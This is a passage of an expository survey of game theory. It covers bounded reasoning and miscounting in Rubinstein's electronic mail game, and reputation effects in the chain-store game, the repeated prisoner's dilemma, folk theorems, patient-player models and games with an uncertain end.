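| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

In the first version, the induction stops for each player after about half as many messages as their level. Because it goes further at every higher level, no number of messages stops it for every player. In the second version, it stops for the whole population after Row has sent two messages and Column one. A level-10 player can follow a longer argument but has no reason to use it, because most opponents would not follow it.

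Strzalecki proves that some number of messages is enough for players at all levels to choose B, if they do not concentrate too much of their belief on the levels just below their own. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 19/30, which leaves 11/30 for lower levels. He also adds players who reason without limit and know how common such players are. They too choose B after enough messages, as long as they make up less than a third of the population. If they make up one fifth, for instance, each expects a payoff of at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from B, even if all the other unlimited reasoners play A.

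These results depend heavily on how level-0 players behave. Many level-k models assume that they choose at random. If they choose A and B with equal probability, a level-1 player expects −0.5 from B even when the game is certainly GB, so everyone above level 0 plays A. The model predicts coordination if level-0 players choose B with a probability above 2/3. If level-0 players instead wait for a hundred messages before they switch to B, the other levels can still coordinate after some larger number of messages.

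Strzalecki also considers a version in which level-0 players may do anything. This version allows more actions at higher levels than ordinary rationalizability does, much as limited reasoning allowed both actions in Heifetz and Kets's investment game.

Germano, Weinstein and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Uncertain rationality, depth of reasoning and robustness in games with incomplete information*, study a wide class of such doubts. They find that the discontinuity persists if the players' confidence in each other's rationality persists at high orders of belief, and disappears if that confidence vanishes at those orders. This fits the calculation for δ, where it is common knowledge that each player has confidence 1 − δ in the other's rationality.

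### Players who lose count

In *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, Dulleck (2002) assumes that players choose sensibly but cannot always tell one number of messages from the next. In his example, a faulty machine shows 17 for two turns and then jumps to 19. Suppose Row has this machine and both players know it.

Up to 16 messages, the induction works as usual and both play A. When Row's screen shows 17, the true count is 17 or 18, and Column may have sent 16, 17 or 18 messages. The four possible states have relative weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and Column has sent only 16 in the first. Row therefore gives that case a probability of 29 per cent. If Column plays B from 17 onwards, B brings Row

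0.71 − 2(0.29) = 0.13,

so Row plays it. Column, having sent 17, knows that Row's screen shows 17 and plays B as well.

The induction stops at 17 and does not start again. A Row who has sent 40 messages sees the correct number and knows exactly as much about the count as in Rubinstein's game, but now plays B because the fault at 17 changes what Column does at every higher number. Always playing A is still an equilibrium, but there is also one in which both players choose B in GB if the first 33 messages arrive. This happens 3 per cent of the time when ε is 0.1, 72 per cent when it is 0.01 and 97 per cent when it is 0.001. More reliable messages therefore help here, and the expected payoff approaches its common-knowledge level as ε goes to 0.

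Neither player needs to be sure that the other will lose count. Dulleck lets the probability of losing track rise with the number of messages. With the payoffs used here, Column plays B at the first number of messages where she believes the probability that Row has lost track is at least 11/30. Players who count in groups can also avoid the induction, unless their groups overlap in the same even way as the single messages in Rubinstein's game.

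### Is common knowledge needed for coordination?

In their 1995 textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*, Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi call common knowledge "a prerequisite for day-to-day activities of coordination and agreement". If they are right, people who coordinate must have it. Lederman disagrees. The theorems show only that if the players commonly know that they are rational, along with other background facts, they need common knowledge to coordinate. Sensible people would attack after a few messages, so he concludes that at least one of these assumptions is false.

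The textbook's claim is most convincing when coordination has to be guaranteed, as in the original proof about the two generals. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) describes a family of games in which players can avoid a losing state if and only if they attain common knowledge at a particular point. An engineer who needs such a guarantee cannot get it from a belief that the other machine will probably act. Lederman's players accept some risk, and R2 sometimes plays B alone.

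*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) cites experiments on market collaboration, charity and helping strangers in which people chose differently after a public announcement than after private messages. Lederman replies that people may be responding to publicity in the everyday sense, which doesn't require everyone to know that everyone knows, and so on without end.

Lederman denies that the paradox returns if we stipulate that the generals commonly believe each other to be rational. He agrees that such generals would not attack, but says our intuition is that attacking could make sense for generals, not that it could make sense for generals with that belief. He also doesn't think rationality requires the belief. A rational person need not be certain of the laws of physics, and another person's rationality is no more a truth of logic than those laws are. He compares common knowledge of rationality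 to the point masses of classical physics, which simplify calculations but do not show that real bridges have no length.

Lederman's argument is weaker at identifying which assumption fails. He admits that one could instead drop common knowledge that the generals believe whatever follows from their separate beliefs taken together. He prefers to blame common knowledge of rationality partly because level-k models predict behaviour in experiments better than models that assume it. Morris sees no paradox and treats the game as a starting point for studying bank runs and currency crises. Takamiya and Tanaka think both views can be right, since A is a reasonable prediction when the players are close enough to common knowledge of rationality, and B may be possible when they are not.

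Lederman is right that the theorems do not show that coordination in general requires common knowledge. But a lack of common knowledge of rationality explains coordination only if some type's doubt is large enough and favours B. A suspicion that Column always plays A, for example, only gives Row another reason to play A.

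## How a one-in-a-thousand chance of a committed type changes a repeated game

In the electronic mail game, doubt about rationality can lead rational players to choose B only if some player's doubt is large. In a long repeated game, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a player is a committed type can change what rational players do in almost every round, because they have time to profit from being mistaken for that type.

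### The chain-store game

A chain store has a branch in each of 100 towns. In one town after another, a local firm sees what happened in the earlier towns and decides whether to open a competing shop. If the firm enters, the chain store either accommodates it by sharing the market or fights it with a price war that hurts both. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) introduced this game. In the version used in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), the payoffs in each town depend on two numbers, *a* and *b*, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* is between 0 and 1.

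| | Entrant | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant stays out** | 0 | a |
| **Entrant enters, store accommodates** | b | 0 |
| **Entrant enters, store fights** | b − 1 | −1 |

The examples below set a to 2 and b to 1/2.

Backward induction starts in the last town. Fighting there costs the store 1 and there are no later entrants to deter, so the store accommodates and the entrant enters. Fighting in the town before that, as a warning, would not change what happens in the last town, so the store accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 100 firms enter and the store earns nothing, whereas it would earn 200 if it could deter them all.

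Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the store has fought every entrant so far, the next one should still expect accommodation, because the argument does not depend on past play. Selten thought a real store would fight early on, and he called the conflict between this plausible behaviour and the theory a paradox. He expected limits on human rationality to resolve it.

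The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma unravels in the same way, and both players defect in every round of every Nash equilibrium. But the chain-store game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the store plans to fight every entrant and nobody enters. Backward induction eliminates that equilibrium because the store would not carry out its threat in the last town.

### From one town to many

Kreps and Wilson add a small probability ε that the store is strong, meaning it gets 0 from fighting an entrant and −1 from accommodating one. An ordinary store has the payoffs in the table. Only the store knows which kind it is. In the equilibrium described here, a strong store always fights, so the entrants can treat it as a committed type. Let p be an entrant's current belief that the store is strong.

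With one town left, an ordinary store accommodates and a strong one fights. The entrant's expected payoff from entering is

p(b − 1) + (1 − p)b = b − p,

so it stays out if p is greater than b.

Suppose two towns are left and a firm has entered the first of them. If the store accommodates, it reveals that it is ordinary, so the last firm enters too and the store gets 0 in both towns. If it fights, it loses 1 now but gains *a* if the last firm stays out.

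When p is greater than b, an ordinary store is certain to fight if the first of the two firms enters. A committed store would fight too, so the last firm learns nothing from the fight, still puts the chance of a committed store at p, and stays out. The first firm foresees the fight and also stays out.

When p is less than b, an ordinary store can neither always fight nor always accommodate in equilibrium. If it always fought, the last firm would learn nothing from a fight and enter anyway, so the store would gain nothing by fighting. If it never fought, a fight would prove that the store was strong and keep the last firm out, so an ordinary store would want to fight. It therefore fights with a probability that leaves the last firm indifferent about entering. The firm's belief after a fight that the store is strong must then be exactly b. By Bayes' rule, this belief is p divided by the overall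 probability of a fight, counting both kinds of store, which makes that overall probability p/b.

The first of the two firms expects b − p/b from entering, so it stays out if p is greater than b². After a fight, the last firm is indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out with probability 1/a. An ordinary store then expects to gain a × 1/a = 1 from fighting, which equals the loss from the fight, so it is willing to randomise.

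The same steps work for any number of towns. Suppose that with n − 1 towns left, the entrant stays out when its belief is above bⁿ⁻¹. With n towns left, an ordinary store fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. If p is lower, it fights just often enough for the belief after a fight to be bⁿ⁻¹, so the overall probability of a fight is p/bⁿ⁻¹. The entrant stays out if this is greater than b, or in other words if

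p > bⁿ.

### Ninety-one towns out of a hundred

Let the prior probability that the store is strong be 0.001. As long as nobody enters, nobody learns anything about the store, so the belief stays at 0.001.

| Towns left | Belief needed to deter entry | Chance of a fight after entry | Entrant's expected payoff from entering | Entrant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 1 | −0.5 | stays out |
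| 11 | 0.0005 | 1 | −0.5 | stays out |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.512 | −0.012 | stays out |
| 9 | 0.00195 | 0.256 | 0.244 | enters |

The first 91 firms stay out, although each is 99.9 per cent sure that a fight would cost the store money. An ordinary store earns 182 from their towns and, on average, nothing from the last nine.

With nine towns left, a firm enters. An ordinary store fights it about 26 per cent of the time. If the store accommodates, every remaining firm enters. If it fights, the firms' belief that it is strong rises from 0.001 to 1/256. The next firm is then indifferent and stays out half the time. If that firm enters and the store fights again, the belief doubles to 1/128. If it stays out, the belief remains at 1/256 while the threshold for deterring entry rises to 1/128, so the firm after it is certain to enter.

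In Milgrom and Roberts's model, each store has its own cost of fighting and each entrant has its own alternative to entering, and other firms cannot see these amounts. Each firm has a definite best choice, so an ordinary store need not toss a coin to decide. The other firms can only put a probability on what it will choose.

Kreps and Wilson's solution is a sequential equilibrium, in which each player's plan is best at every point in the game, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Suppose two towns are left and the store is strong with probability 2/3. In another sequential equilibrium, the first firm enters and even a strong store accommodates it, because the last firm would interpret a fight as a sign of weakness and enter. Kreps and Wilson find this interpretation implausible. If a fight can never make a store seem less likely to be strong, their solution is the only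 sequential equilibrium, apart from ties. Milgrom and Roberts do not need this condition, because their strong store fights by rule, whatever the entrants would think.

### Why so few towns are enough

Taking logarithms of the condition p > bⁿ shows how many towns must remain for a prior of ε to deter entry:

n > ln(1/ε) / ln(1/b).

With b at 1/2, a prior of one in a thousand requires 10 remaining towns, one in a million requires 20 and one in a billion requires 30. More towns are needed when entry is more attractive. For a prior of one in a thousand, the number is 5 when b is 0.2 and 66 when b is 0.9, because an entrant with little to lose from a fight is harder to deter.

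Kreps and Wilson explain why this number grows so slowly. A firm enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most b. Since a strong store always fights, each fight after such an entry multiplies the believed probability that the store is strong by at least 1/b. If b is 1/2, that probability at least doubles each time. Starting from one in a thousand, ten doublings would take it past 1, so only a handful of firms can be willing to enter, whether the store has a hundred branches or a million.

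Milgrom and Roberts obtain a similar limit when firms differ. In their example, an entrant gets 1 if the store accommodates it, 0 if the store fights, and at least 0.75 if it stays out, so b is at most 1/4. If the store fights every time and the initial odds of a committed fighter are about one in a thousand, at most 4 firms enter. The maximum rises to 9 at odds of one in a million and 14 at one in a billion.

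The number of encounters matters more than how long they take. Suppose the store faces one of the 100 towns each year. If each year's challenge is split into ten, each for a tenth of the stakes, entry still begins with nine challenges left, so it is confined to the final year instead of the last nine.

The store also has to care enough about the future. If it values a payoff one town later at δ times a payoff now, the most it can gain by fighting once and deterring everyone afterwards is aδ/(1 − δ). When δ is below 1/(a + 1), which is 1/3 here, this gain is less than the 1 it loses by fighting, so an ordinary store gives in at the first entry, however many towns remain.

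### The order of limits

The next table gives the number of firms that stay out for certain at the start of the game, with b at 1/2.

| Prior probability of a strong store | 5 towns | 10 towns | 20 towns | 100 towns | 1,000 towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 0 | 1 | 11 | 91 | 991 |
| one in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 81 | 981 |
| one in a billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 971 |

For a fixed number of towns N, play approaches Selten's outcome as the prior ε goes to zero. Once ε is below bᴺ, the first firm enters, and the store fights it with probability ε/bᴺ⁻¹. With five towns, that probability is 1.6 per cent for a prior of one in a thousand and 0.0016 per cent for one in a million.

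As the number of towns grows with the prior fixed, the last few towns make up a smaller share of the total, so an ordinary store's average payoff per town approaches a, or 2 in the example, for every positive prior. At a prior of exactly zero, the average is 0 for every N. To use backward induction for a chain of 100 towns, a forecaster would therefore have to be sure that the probability entrants assign to the store being strong is below 8 × 10⁻³¹. It is hard to imagine evidence about a real firm that could justify that.

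With a fixed number of towns, the outcome converges to Selten's as the prior shrinks, but Milgrom and Roberts observe that the entrants' plans do not. In the equilibrium above, a firm that has just seen the store fight stays out with probability 1/2, however small the prior, whereas in Selten's solution it would enter. This difference rarely affects what happens, because fights are very rare when the prior is small. But it means that the limit of the equilibrium plans is not an equilibrium of the game with no doubt about the store's type, so sequential equilibrium is not upper hemicontinuous here.

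### The prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat player

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) applies the same idea to a game in which both players could gain from a reputation. Subtracting 1 from the payoffs used earlier and halving the result gives each player 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets t = 1.5, and the cooperator gets s = −0.5. With probability ε, Row can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying Column's last move. Otherwise, Row is rational. Column is rational with probability 1.

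A worst case shows why Column might cooperate. In an example from *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993), here with the payoffs above, the game lasts 10,001 rounds. Row has a one per cent chance of being a player who cooperates until Column defects and then defects for ever. Suppose that Row otherwise defects in every round. If Column cooperates until the last round, but switches to defection as soon as Row defects, she expects

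0.01(10,000 + 1.5) + 0.99(−0.5) = 99.52.

If she always defects, she expects only 0.015 points. She loses half a point by testing Row, but may gain thousands of rounds of cooperation. A rational Row would be foolish to defect at once against someone who is prepared to cooperate for so long.

Kreps and colleagues prove that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper bound that depends on ε but not on the length of the game. They consider a point at which n rounds are left and Column assigns probability q to Row being the tit-for-tat player.

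1. If it becomes common knowledge that Row is rational, ordinary backward induction applies. Both players defect from then on and get 0.

2. If Column defects, a rational Row defects in the next round. A tit-for-tat player would retaliate, so cooperating would give Row away and leave him with 0 from then on. Defecting pays more immediately and cannot leave him with less later.

3. Column can cooperate until Row defects and then defect for ever. If she cooperated in the previous round, this brings her at least qn + s, since she gets n from a tit-for-tat player and loses at most one round's cooperation to a rational one. If she defected in the previous round, she must first put up with Row's retaliation, and can expect at least q(n − 1) + 2s.

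4. A rational Row can imitate tit-for-tat. His total will then be within t − s of Column's, because every time she exploits him, except perhaps the last, he gets even before he cooperates again. He can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) + 3s − t.

5. Suppose that Column has just cooperated. If Row defects, he reveals himself and gets at most t in total. If he cooperates, he gets at least s now and, by the previous step, at least q(n − 2) + 3s − t afterwards. Cooperating is therefore better if n is greater than (2t − 4s + 2q)/q. Until the game reaches its final phase, a rational Row behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player, so Column learns nothing and q stays at ε.

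6. During this long first phase, Column faces tit-for-tat whoever Row is. Compared with steady cooperation, each defection costs her at least c, which is the smaller of 2 − t − s and 1. The most she could hope to recover in the final phase is limited, so she defects at most (2t − 5s + 2ε)/(εc) times before it begins.

7. Each of these defections spoils at most two rounds, her own and the one in which Row retaliates.

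Adding the final phase to the spoiled rounds gives the bound:

(2t − 4s + 2ε)/ε + 2(2t − 5s + 2ε)/(εc).

With the payoffs used here, c is 1 and the bound simplifies to 16/ε + 6. Kreps and colleagues also derive a tighter result for equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated, meaning that no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. In these equilibria, neither player defects until at most 5/ε + 3 rounds are left.

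| Chance of a tit-for-tat player | Most rounds with any defection | Last rounds that may include defection, in undominated equilibria | Least cooperation in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 166 | 53 | 99.98% |
| 0.01 | 1,606 | 503 | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 16,006 | 5,003 | 98.4% |

These bounds grow in proportion to 1/ε, much faster than the logarithm in the chain-store game. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a tit-for-tat player, the theorem guarantees nothing about a game of 10,000 rounds. But the proof relies on worst cases, and Kreps and colleagues note that the bounds are loose. If Column were certain that Row played tit-for-tat, she would defect only in the last round, yet the second formula would still allow defection in the last eight. The theorem therefore establishes that players mostly cooperate in a long enough game, but it gives a poor estimate of the length required.

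The order of limits matters here too. If the number of rounds is fixed and ε shrinks to zero, any limit of equilibria must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with ε = 0. Both players defect in every round of every such equilibrium, so cooperation disappears. If ε is fixed and the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds with cooperation approaches 100 per cent.

The result also depends on what Column is unsure about. Tit-for-tat responds to earlier rounds, so doubt about Row's payoffs within a single round cannot produce it. Kreps and colleagues consider a small chance that a player prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other. If only one player might have this preference, both defect throughout. If each player thinks the other might have it, one equilibrium has cooperation until near the end, but another does not.

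### Why rational players imitate the rare type

The committed types have almost no direct effect. Of every 1,000 stores, 999 are ordinary, and they deter entry because they do better by behaving like strong ones. Entrants know that the store they face is probably imitating a strong one. But a price war costs them the same either way, so an entrant who expects a fight has no reason to find out which kind of store it faces. Similarly, Column does not mind whether Row is sincere as long as Row keeps cooperating.

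This explains the contrast with the electronic mail game, where each player acts once and has no later round in which to benefit from a reputation. A one per cent chance that Column always plays B therefore adds only one percentage point to Row's confidence that Column will play B. In a repeated game, the same chance gives Column a reason to play B even when Column is not committed to it.

Imitating a committed type works only if the imitator has something to lose by stopping. An ordinary store that accommodates once can never again pass for a strong one, and a Row who defects against a cooperative Column immediately reveals that he was imitating. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that they chose a model in which a single act destroys a reputation, and suggest that this fragility makes reputations powerful.

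*The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) describes the mechanism more generally by dividing a long game into a main part and an end-game. Backward induction unravels cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because its end-game has only one equilibrium, so players cannot use it to reward or punish earlier behaviour. If the end-game has several equilibria that give each player sufficiently different payoffs, a wide range of behaviour becomes possible in the main part. A small chance of a committed type is one way to create such an end-game, since Column's treatment of Row near the end can now depend on whether Row has kept up the imitation.

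The players need only believe that committed types might exist. *Hope springs eternal* (Conlon, 2003) considers the case where this belief is false and players take part in many such games. They eventually learn that there are no cooperative types, and cooperation breaks down.

### When everyone knows that the store is ordinary

The store's reputation can matter even if everyone knows its payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two entrants and three equally likely states.

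| State | The store | What the store knows | What the first entrant knows | What the second entrant knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always fights | the state is 1 | the state is 1 | the state is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | ordinary | the state is 2 or 3 | the state is 2 | the state is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | ordinary | the state is 2 or 3 | the state is 3 | the state is 3 |

An entrant gets 0.8 if it stays out, 1 if it enters and the store accommodates, and 0 if it enters and the store fights. The store gets 1 in a market nobody enters, 0 if it accommodates, and −0.2 if it fights.

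Suppose the state is 3. All three firms know that the store is ordinary, and the first entrant and the store even have common knowledge of it. But the store cannot exclude state 2, where the second entrant would think it might be a fighter. If the store fights the first entrant, it loses 0.2. In state 2, the second entrant cannot tell an ordinary store from a fighter and so expects 0.5 from entering, which is less than 0.8. It stays out, and the store gains 1. In state 3, the second entrant enters anyway. The store thinks these two states equally likely and expects

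−0.2 + (1/2)(1) = 0.3

from fighting, compared with 0 from accommodating. The first entrant foresees this and stays out, although it knows that the store would prefer to accommodate it if there were no second entrant.

Kreps and colleagues extend this to the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, Row is almost certainly rational, Column knows that he is, and Row knows that she knows, but Column is unsure whether Row knows that she knows. Row still imitates tit-for-tat until near the end, and Column pretends to be fooled because doing so benefits her too. They note that one can move the doubt to any higher order in the same way. As in the electronic mail game, many orders of mutual knowledge do not restore the prediction that common knowledge would give.

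### When both sides can build a reputation

So far, only the store has had a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single entrant that faces the same store repeatedly and may itself be strong, meaning that it gains from entering even if the store fights. An ordinary entrant then keeps entering and an ordinary store keeps fighting, each hoping the other will give in. As the fight continues, each side thinks it more likely that the other is strong.

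They solve a version in which either side can give in at any moment. When a = 2 and b = 1/2, the fight is evenly balanced if the probability that the entrant is strong equals the square root of the probability that the store is. If each is strong with probability 0.01, the entrant would need a probability of 0.1 to be evenly matched, so it stays out from the start with probability 0.9. If it does enter, the store's belief that it is strong rises to 0.1 and a fight begins. The fight has a 35 per cent chance of still going on halfway through the game. By the time one per cent of the game is left, any ordinary player has given in.

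The store has the advantage because it risks 1 for every 2 it could gain, while the entrant risks 1/2 for every 1/2 it could gain. So when both sides can build a reputation, one can have a large advantage even if the doubts about each are equally small, and both may lose money for much of the game.

### Where the doubt comes from

Rosenthal had already argued in 1981 that the paradox results from assuming complete information. He proposed that players should assign their own probabilities to all later moves and then choose as if making a decision alone. An entrant who expects the store to repeat its past behaviour would then stay out after a few fights, and a store that expects such entrants would fight. Kreps and Wilson object that this makes the prediction depend on an arbitrary assumption about how entrants respond, but concede that their own model instead depends on an arbitrary assumption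 about what entrants are unsure of. They suspect that a theorist could derive almost any outcome by choosing the initial doubt cleverly enough, and say that game theory doesn't help with that choice.

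## The kind of departure matters as much as its size

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that Kreps and Wilson's suspicion was nearly right. They considered feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold them to. For almost any such payoffs, there is a committed type that, however unlikely, gives a long enough finite game an equilibrium with approximately those payoffs.

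### Choosing the type to fit the outcome

In one repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The players watch a coin toss before each round. On heads both cooperate, and on tails Column cooperates while Row defects, so Row averages 3.5 and Column 1.5. Suppose each player has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being committed to this pattern until someone departs from it, and then to defecting forever.

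A rational Column can depart from the pattern or follow it. If Row is not committed and abandons the pattern at once, following it costs her at most 4. If Row is committed, she gains about half a point per round over mutual defection for the rest of the game. Following the pattern is therefore better if

0.001 × 0.5 × (rounds left) > 4,

or when more than about 8,000 rounds remain. In a game of a million rounds, there is an equilibrium in which a rational Column lets Row exploit her on every tails for more than 99 per cent of the game. The same calculation works for other patterns.

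| Pattern the committed types follow | Average payoffs (Row, Column) | Final rounds in which it may break down |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | about 2,000 |
| Row exploits Column on tails | 3.5, 1.5 | about 8,000 |
| Both cooperate in one round out of twenty | 1.1, 1.1 | about 40,000 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, which is also the payoff from mutual defection. In other games, opponents can hold a player's payoff below what any one-round equilibrium gives, so the committed type has to punish more harshly. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin divide the game into three phases. In the first and longest phase, if either player departs from the pattern, both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to it. In a short transition, they finish any punishment already under way but do not react to new departures.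 In the end-game, a committed player punishes an opponent who departed during the transition, and otherwise plays a one-round equilibrium. This threat does not unravel, because the committed player carries it out even when it has nothing left to gain.

The theorem needs an extra condition for three or more players. Suppose three players each choose one of two actions, and all get 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, but then they also get 0. Fudenberg and Maskin show that even if the game repeats forever, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4 on average.

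Despite the theorem, a forecaster who knows which types the players suspect may be able to predict a good deal. The theorem establishes that *some* equilibrium has the chosen payoffs, whereas the bound that Kreps and colleagues derived for a tit-for-tat type holds in every sequential equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by how plausible its committed type is. People who cooperate until someone betrays them are much easier to imagine than people who accept exploitation only on tails.

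Some types don't change the prediction, such as a chain store that always accommodates entrants, when the chance of facing one is small (Wolitzky 2024, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*). Wolitzky adds that Fudenberg and Maskin's models include only the type tailored to the desired outcome, so they don't show what happens when players suspect many types at once.

### A patient player with short-lived opponents

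In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) found a setting in which the other types hardly matter. One long-lived player meets a new opponent in each round, and each opponent cares only about that round. In *Reputation Effects*, Mailath (2007) illustrates the result with a firm and its customers.

| | Customer buys the expensive product | Customer buys the cheap product |
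|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes a high effort** | Firm 2, customer 3 | Firm 0, customer 2 |
| **Firm makes a low effort** | Firm 3, customer 0 | Firm 1, customer 1 |

Low effort earns the firm more in any single round, so customers buy the cheap product and the firm gets 1. If the game continues forever and everyone knows the firm's payoffs, a patient firm can average any payoff from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. The firm would like to commit to high effort, because customers buy the expensive product when they think high effort is at least 50 per cent likely.

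Now suppose that customers see past efforts and give a probability of 0.001 to a firm that always makes a high effort. An ordinary firm can copy it. As with fights in the chain-store game, each high effort that a customer thought at most q likely multiplies the probability of the committed type by at least 1/q. The number of such customers is therefore at most

ln(0.001) / ln(q).

This allows 9 doubtful customers when q is 0.5, as in the example, and 65 when q is 0.9.

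In the worst case for the firm, the doubtful customers come first. The firm gets 0 from each of them and 2 from everyone afterwards. If δ is the weight on a payoff one round later, the firm's discounted average payoff is 2δ⁹. In equilibrium, the firm must do at least this well, since it could always copy the committed type.

| Prior probability of the committed firm | Most customers who doubt a high effort | Firm's guaranteed average, δ = 0.99 | Firm's guaranteed average, δ = 0.999 |
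|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 9 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| one in a million | 19 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| one in a billion | 29 | 1.49 | 1.94 |

The guarantee covers every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types the customers suspect. For instance, they may also suspect that the firm makes a high effort only in even-numbered rounds, or only until some date. Fudenberg and Maskin's construction does not work here because the firm cannot later reward or punish a customer who never returns, so she responds only to the effort she expects today.

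The proof also requires very little knowledge of rationality. According to Wolitzky, customers need only respond optimally to their beliefs, and the firm need only respond optimally to customers who do so.

A forecaster still has to know that customers consider the right type possible. If customers suspect only that the firm might always choose low effort, the range from 1 to 2 remains. The firm must also expect a long future, a condition that *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) emphasises. A firm that would go bankrupt after nine bad rounds gains nothing from the tenth customer's good opinion.

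Long-lived opponents create a different problem, because an opponent who sees the firm behave well may fear that it will turn on him as soon as he trusts it. Wolitzky describes an extreme case that Cripps and Thomas published in 1997. Two players get 1 each if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. If they are patient enough and the chance is small enough, there is a sequential equilibrium in which both average almost nothing, even though coordinating on B would give each of them 1 per round. A player may need to choose B for many rounds without reward to persuade the other, and greater patience does not solve this, because a more patient opponent also needs more convincing before he responds.

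### Reputations that fade

Customers often see results instead of effort. Suppose that a restaurant serves a good meal 90 per cent of the time after a high effort and 30 per cent of the time after a low one. If customers know that it is ordinary, the best average it can achieve in equilibrium is

2 − (1 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 1.83,

because customers must sometimes punish it for bad luck. With a small chance of a committed type, a sufficiently patient restaurant can again expect almost 2.

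Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that this advantage is temporary. After a long run of good meals, one bad meal hardly affects the restaurant's reputation, so an ordinary restaurant will sometimes cut corners. These lapses gradually change the mix of good and bad meals, and customers almost surely learn that the restaurant is ordinary. From then on, play approaches an equilibrium of the game without committed types.

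Three conditions produce this result. Every outcome must be possible after either effort, customers must be able to infer the effort from enough meals, and the committed action must not be part of an equilibrium of the single-round game. If customers saw each effort directly, an ordinary restaurant could keep its reputation forever, because a single lapse would reveal that it was ordinary.

Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee applies to the discounted average payoff from the start of the game, which depends mostly on the early rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the rounds after the thousandth together make up 0.004 per cent of the average's weight. A forecaster who does not know how long a relationship has lasted therefore cannot tell from that guarantee whether the reputation still matters.

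Reputations can last if customers have a continuing reason for doubt. Wolitzky reports a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which a new owner may take over the restaurant each round, with some small probability. At any later date, the restaurant has the same guarantee as a new one whose prior is the original prior multiplied by the probability of a takeover. If both are one in a thousand, that prior is one in a million.

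### Doubt about when the game ends

Cooperation can also survive in a finite game without any committed types. Backward induction requires each player to know which round is last, to know that the other knows, and so on. Neyman's *Cooperation in Repeated Games* (1999) shows that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough for cooperation.

For example, suppose a game lasts at least 1,000 rounds, and each longer length is 60 per cent as likely as the length one round shorter. The average length is 1,001.5 rounds, and the chance of 20 or more extra rounds is about one in 27,000. Row can't tell 1,000 from 1,001, or 1,002 from 1,003, and so on. Column recognises 1,000, but can't tell 1,001 from 1,002, or 1,003 from 1,004, and so on. Each player therefore always knows the length to within one round.

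Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects or they know they are in the last round, and the true length is 1,002 rounds. When the game continues after round 1,001, Column knows one round remains, and she will defect in it. In that round, Row still thinks there may be another.

| | Row's probability | Row's total if he cooperates now | Row's total if he defects now |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the last round | 0.625 | 0 | 1 |
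| One more round follows | 0.375 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| **Expected total** | | **2.625** | **2.5** |

So Row cooperates, and the players cooperate in every round except the last, when Column exploits him. This is an equilibrium as long as each extra round is at least half as likely as the one before. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium.

The game's possible lengths must have no commonly known upper limit. If the players commonly knew that the game could not last beyond round 1,000,000, cooperation would unravel backward from that round, even if the chance of getting near it was negligible.

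Neyman's departure is smaller than the one in this example. In *Cooperation in repeated games*, he describes it in three ways:

- the players always know the length T to within a fixed number of rounds;
- with probability 1 − ε, they know T exactly, and this is mutual knowledge of order εT;
- T's deviation from its average is exponentially small.

If the game has a thousand rounds and ε is 0.01, the players would know its exact length 99 per cent of the time, with mutual knowledge of order 10. Mutual knowledge of that order supports backward induction over only about the last ten rounds.

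Neyman proves that, with this kind of doubt, repeating any one-round game has subgame-perfect equilibria that approximate any feasible outcome giving the players at least their guaranteed minimum, not just cooperation. A forecaster who knows only that players are slightly unsure when the game ends can therefore say that backward induction may fail, but not what will replace it. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, reaches a related result for players who each have a private deadline by which the game must end. They can cooperate even if their deadlines are so strongly correlated that the ending time is arbitrarily close to common knowledge.

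### Players who settle for nearly the best

The players may also know everything about the game but settle for responses that are only close to optimal. Roy Radner's 1980 paper *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* studies competing firms that behave this way.

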